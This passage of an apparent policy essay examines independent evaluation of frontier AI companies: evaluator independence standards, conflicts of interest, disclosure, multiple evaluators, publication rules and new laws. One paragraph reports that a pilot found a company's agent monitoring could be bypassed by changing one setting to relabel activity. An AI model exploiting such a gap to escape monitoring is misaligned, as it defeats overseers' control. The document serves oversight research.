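- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its reports.
- It lets companies ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of unfavourable findings, and says whether any removal affects its conclusions.

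SecureBio goes beyond the standard by keeping some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions the company might have seen than on the private ones, the company may have trained it on those questions. This safeguards the evaluation whatever the evaluator's sympathies.

The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators followed in September 2026, after several AI companies' chief executives had endorsed the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

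1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. Companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make rewards depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourage them to report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit, and must let evaluators speak directly to their boards.
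4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding arrangements should assure evaluators that their money will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

The fifth condition does the most to help evaluators find problems, as METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 shows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the company monitored only activity that its software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and took it outside the monitoring. An evaluator who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding this gap.

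However, access doesn't lower the reporting threshold, and may raise it if evaluators grow fond of the people they work with. *Embedded Assessments* suggests having colleagues from outside the company occasionally review the findings. This would cost less than rotating evaluators between sites, as nuclear regulators do, and the evaluators would keep their knowledge of the company's systems.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

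Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard would let obviously compromised evaluators pass as independent. He wrote the essay after people involved in the Forum responded to his first one by pointing him to AEF-1.

His clearest complaint is about the checklist's question on jobs, which asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

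In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. His source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR had told readers more than the question required. This counts in METR's favour, but a less candid evaluator could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing more, so the question is too narrow.

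Asking about the past four years would be an easy fix, since people would have to disclose old jobs but could still take part. A job offer during the evaluation is more serious. The evidence from prosecutors and SEC lawyers doesn't settle whether hoping for a future job makes people lenient, but here the company being evaluated would be deciding whether to hire the evaluator. Removing that person from the evaluation would be a reasonable precaution.

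He also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar that company's competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out Goodfire as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

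An evaluator's tie to one of OpenAI's rivals would make its warnings about OpenAI less convincing and its findings of no problems more convincing. The tie wouldn't necessarily make the evaluator less thorough, and might make it more so. Requiring evaluators to disclose such ties is therefore more useful than banning the ties, provided that readers also hear from an evaluator without the same tie.

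Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves the company to found an evaluation organisation and then assesses his former employer. No specific question on the checklist would reveal the conflict.

His other two objections are that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that it can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluation. Disclosing the stakes would let readers see which way donors might bias an evaluator. It would do less to make the evaluation thorough, because the evaluator would still need the donors' money.

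Future access is harder to protect, because a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, but its only examples involve lawsuits and funding. Adan and colleagues suggest multi-year access agreements that state in writing how long access lasts and how the parties can renew it.

In the earlier example of retaliation, an evaluator that published had a one-in-five chance of losing access that would have led to three more correct warnings, so it published only when it was more than 80% sure. If such a contract cut the risk to one in twenty, the evaluator would lose an average of 0.15 future warnings by publishing, and it would publish when it was more than 57.5% sure. It would warn more often, but each warning would be weaker evidence. The pressure would return as the contract neared its end, so the parties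 should agree on renewal well before the evaluator's last report.

In defense of the current arrangements, *Embedded Assessments* argues that excluding everyone with past connections to an AI company would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the necessary expertise. It argues instead for disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their seriousness. The shortage of experts is a good reason not to ban former employees, but it doesn't justify leaving their old jobs off a checklist.

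### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many of these repairs rely on disclosure, which can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar closely, gave them advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

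The advisers who benefited from accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who benefited from high estimates suggested about $20 when this interest was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse and the advisers made more money.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

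An evaluator with disclosed ties to an AI company might likewise become more lenient. Suppose that, in the threshold model, disclosure leads it to raise its threshold from 1 to 1.5. It then issues adverse findings 7% of the time instead of 16%. A clean verdict should lower a reader's estimate of the danger by only 0.14k, but a reader who doesn't realise the threshold has moved will lower it by 0.29k, about twice as much as the verdict justifies.

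The experiment leaves out several things that restrain real evaluators. Its advisers could not give up their conflict of interest, whereas an evaluator can refuse a fee to avoid disclosing it. Evaluators also have reputations to lose, and outsiders can sometimes repeat their tests. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that declaring a conflict solves it, as does the fact that the Dutch psychiatrists ignored funding disclosures they could see on the page.

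Disclosing how an evaluation was arranged may help readers more than listing the evaluator's personal ties. *Audit Cards* (2025) provides a template for reporting how an auditor was selected and paid, what access and computing resources it had, and who reviewed the report. A reader who learns that the company chose the tests and allowed ten days for them can tell which dangers the evaluator probably missed, which is much harder to judge from knowing that a tester once worked at the company.

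### Evaluators with opposite leanings

Another approach is to use evaluators who favour different sides. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole explain why an organisation might get more information from two partisans than from one impartial investigator. Their model resembles a court, where each side's lawyer looks for evidence that helps their client.

Suppose an official will release an AI system with ordinary safeguards unless evidence points clearly one way. The official would block the system if only evidence of danger turned up, relax the safeguards if only evidence of safety did, and keep the ordinary safeguards if both did. Searching for either kind of evidence takes effort and has a 40% chance of success. The official can't observe that effort, so can reward people only according to the final decision.

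If each search has a 40% chance of finding evidence, an impartial investigator who is rewarded whenever the evidence changes the decision has a 40% chance of a reward after one search. Searching for the other kind of evidence too raises that chance only to 48%, because the second search may cancel out the first. An advocate for one side is rewarded if they find evidence and their opponent doesn't, so searching adds 24 percentage points to their chance of a reward, compared with 8 for the investigator's second search. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, and the investigator would have no reason to do it.

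The Forum's letter rightly rules out payments of this kind, because a company that paid for favourable findings would get them. Any advocacy among AI evaluators would have to come from conviction or reputation. The model also assumes that both sides can search, but a critic without access to an AI company's systems can do little to balance an insider who has it.

The same 100 systems can illustrate what agreement between evaluators with opposite leanings would prove. Suppose a hostile evaluator flags 97% of the dangerous systems and 40% of the safe ones, which roughly matches a threshold one standard deviation below the neutral evaluator's. If it sees the same evidence as the sympathetic evaluator, it flags every system the sympathetic evaluator flags, and others too.

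| Verdicts | Systems | Of which dangerous | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find a problem | 8.8 | 8 | 91% |
| Only the hostile evaluator finds a problem | 42.6 | 11.4 | 27% |
| Neither finds a problem | 48.6 | 0.6 | 1% |

When both evaluators report a problem, the hostile one's report adds nothing, and the chance of danger stays at the 91% already implied by the sympathetic one's warning. If they ran separate tests with unrelated errors, agreement would raise the chance to 96%. The hostile evaluator is much more useful when both find a system safe. The sympathetic evaluator's clean verdict leaves a 13% chance of danger, and the hostile evaluator's agreement lowers it to about 1%.

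When the two evaluators disagree, the reader learns little, since the chance that the system is dangerous is 27%, not far from the 20% before any testing. They disagree on over two-fifths of the systems, including more than half of the dangerous ones. In those cases, an official would need the evidence itself or a third evaluator with a threshold between theirs.

AI companies have begun to use several evaluators, but these evaluators don't obviously have opposite leanings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These organisations differ in expertise and in how they earn money, but Anthropic chose all of them.

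Kalkar and colleagues also worry that the pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, that shared friends and ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture". Three evaluators who share a blind spot may agree and still all be wrong. A committee that assigned evaluators paid from a central fund could choose one with a record of criticising the company, which the company has little reason to do itself.

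### Publishing every result

Using several evaluators can also make a published clean verdict less reliable if the company decides which results to publish. Suppose it privately commissions up to five neutral evaluators, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes the first clean verdict. A dangerous system has a 67% chance of getting at least one, so about 13 of the 20 dangerous systems would appear to have passed. Readers who saw only a neutral evaluator's clean verdict would put the chance of danger at 5%, when it was 14%.

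The simplest remedy is for evaluators to announce each evaluation before they begin and publish every result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator record its questions and methods before testing starts, and later distinguish the planned tests from any it added. That would stop a company from quietly dropping a test that went badly, and the evaluator could still follow up surprising results.

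Readers can learn a lot just from knowing that an evaluation took place. Suppose a neutral evaluator tests 100 out of 200 similar systems. The companies let it publish all 76 clean verdicts but block 12 of the 24 adverse findings. Readers who don't know which systems were tested see 112 systems without a verdict, of which 25% are dangerous, hardly more than average. If the evaluator can name the systems it tested, readers can work out that the 12 missing verdicts must be adverse, and that 67% of those systems are dangerous. A company would then gain nothing by blocking a finding, at least among readers who notice the missing verdict.

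Readers can take an evaluator's silence as a warning only if evaluators normally publish their favorable findings. When silence is routine, readers can't tell a blocked warning from an ordinary confidential review. In that case, *Embedded Assessments* is right that announcing a review without its findings provides very limited accountability. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months, with a note on any removals that affect the conclusions. It also recommends that companies publish their plans for acting on the findings. This would make it easier to check a record like the Belfer Center's, where most serious findings had no specific public response.

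METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of publication can vary within three months.

| METR's 2026 publication | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|
| September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Could review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
| October review of the risk report's section on misalignment | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
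| November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Could redact non-public information, but METR could report that it had done so |

METR (2026) disclosed the editing arrangement at the top of its September summary, but readers can't tell whether a mild phrase in it was METR's or Anthropic's, so they can't judge how high METR's own threshold was. The November terms are better in this respect because METR wrote the text and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

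But good terms can still allow large gaps in what evaluators publish. The Forum's letter accepts redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, so it would probably have allowed the November redactions, which removed most of METR's best evidence. The letter also proposes letting evaluators speak directly to a company's board, which would at least put that evidence before people with the authority to act on it.

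Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publishing evidence as well as judgements. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is too early to treat evaluators as auditors checking claims against a standard. If she is right, a verdict on this danger depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, and therefore on the evaluator's leaning. Publishing the evidence would let readers apply their own thresholds. A warning would lose any extra weight it gained from the evaluator's reluctance, but readers would no longer have to guess how reluctant the evaluator was.

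A complete record would also let readers estimate an evaluator's threshold from how often it finds fault, though this would take years. If two of an evaluator's 15 published reports are adverse, its long-run rate of adverse findings could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. In the threshold model, its next warning could be worth as little as 1.0k, close to a neutral evaluator's 0.8k, or as much as 2.5k. Someone would also need to recheck its work, because a low rate could mean high standards of evidence, a weak search or safe systems.

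### What the law requires

All of these rules depend on AI companies' cooperation unless a law compels it. Companies that can choose whether and when to invite an evaluator may invite one mainly when they expect a good result. Some governments have begun to remove that choice.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year |
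| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Independent outside evaluators must test models that could pose systemic risks |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state will approve verification organisations, but no company has to use one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five approved organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months by a federally licensed organisation |

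The Illinois law is the firmest of the American measures, but it still lets companies hire their own auditors. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, though according to Kalkar and colleagues it names no authority to decide who qualifies. The audits will cover compliance with the law, which requires each developer to publish its own safety framework, so auditors may spend much of their time checking whether a company followed a document it wrote. An auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework and miss a dangerous model.

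The EU code goes further on scrutiny because it calls for evaluations of the models themselves. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry them out, but much depends on what counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held on that question. The code also calls for appropriate access without specifying what that means in practice, which leaves companies room to limit what evaluators can examine.

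Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, since those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. That could lead to more systems being evaluated, but it also makes passing worth money, which would give companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator among the approved ones. Courts would need to know about any evaluations a company had failed.

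The level of proof a law requires before officials act can also determine which kind of evaluator is useful. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people. If officials read this as requiring, say, a 75% chance of danger, a neutral evaluator's one-word warning would never be enough. Officials would need either an evaluator known to be reluctant to criticise or a rule that neutral evaluators report how strong their evidence is.
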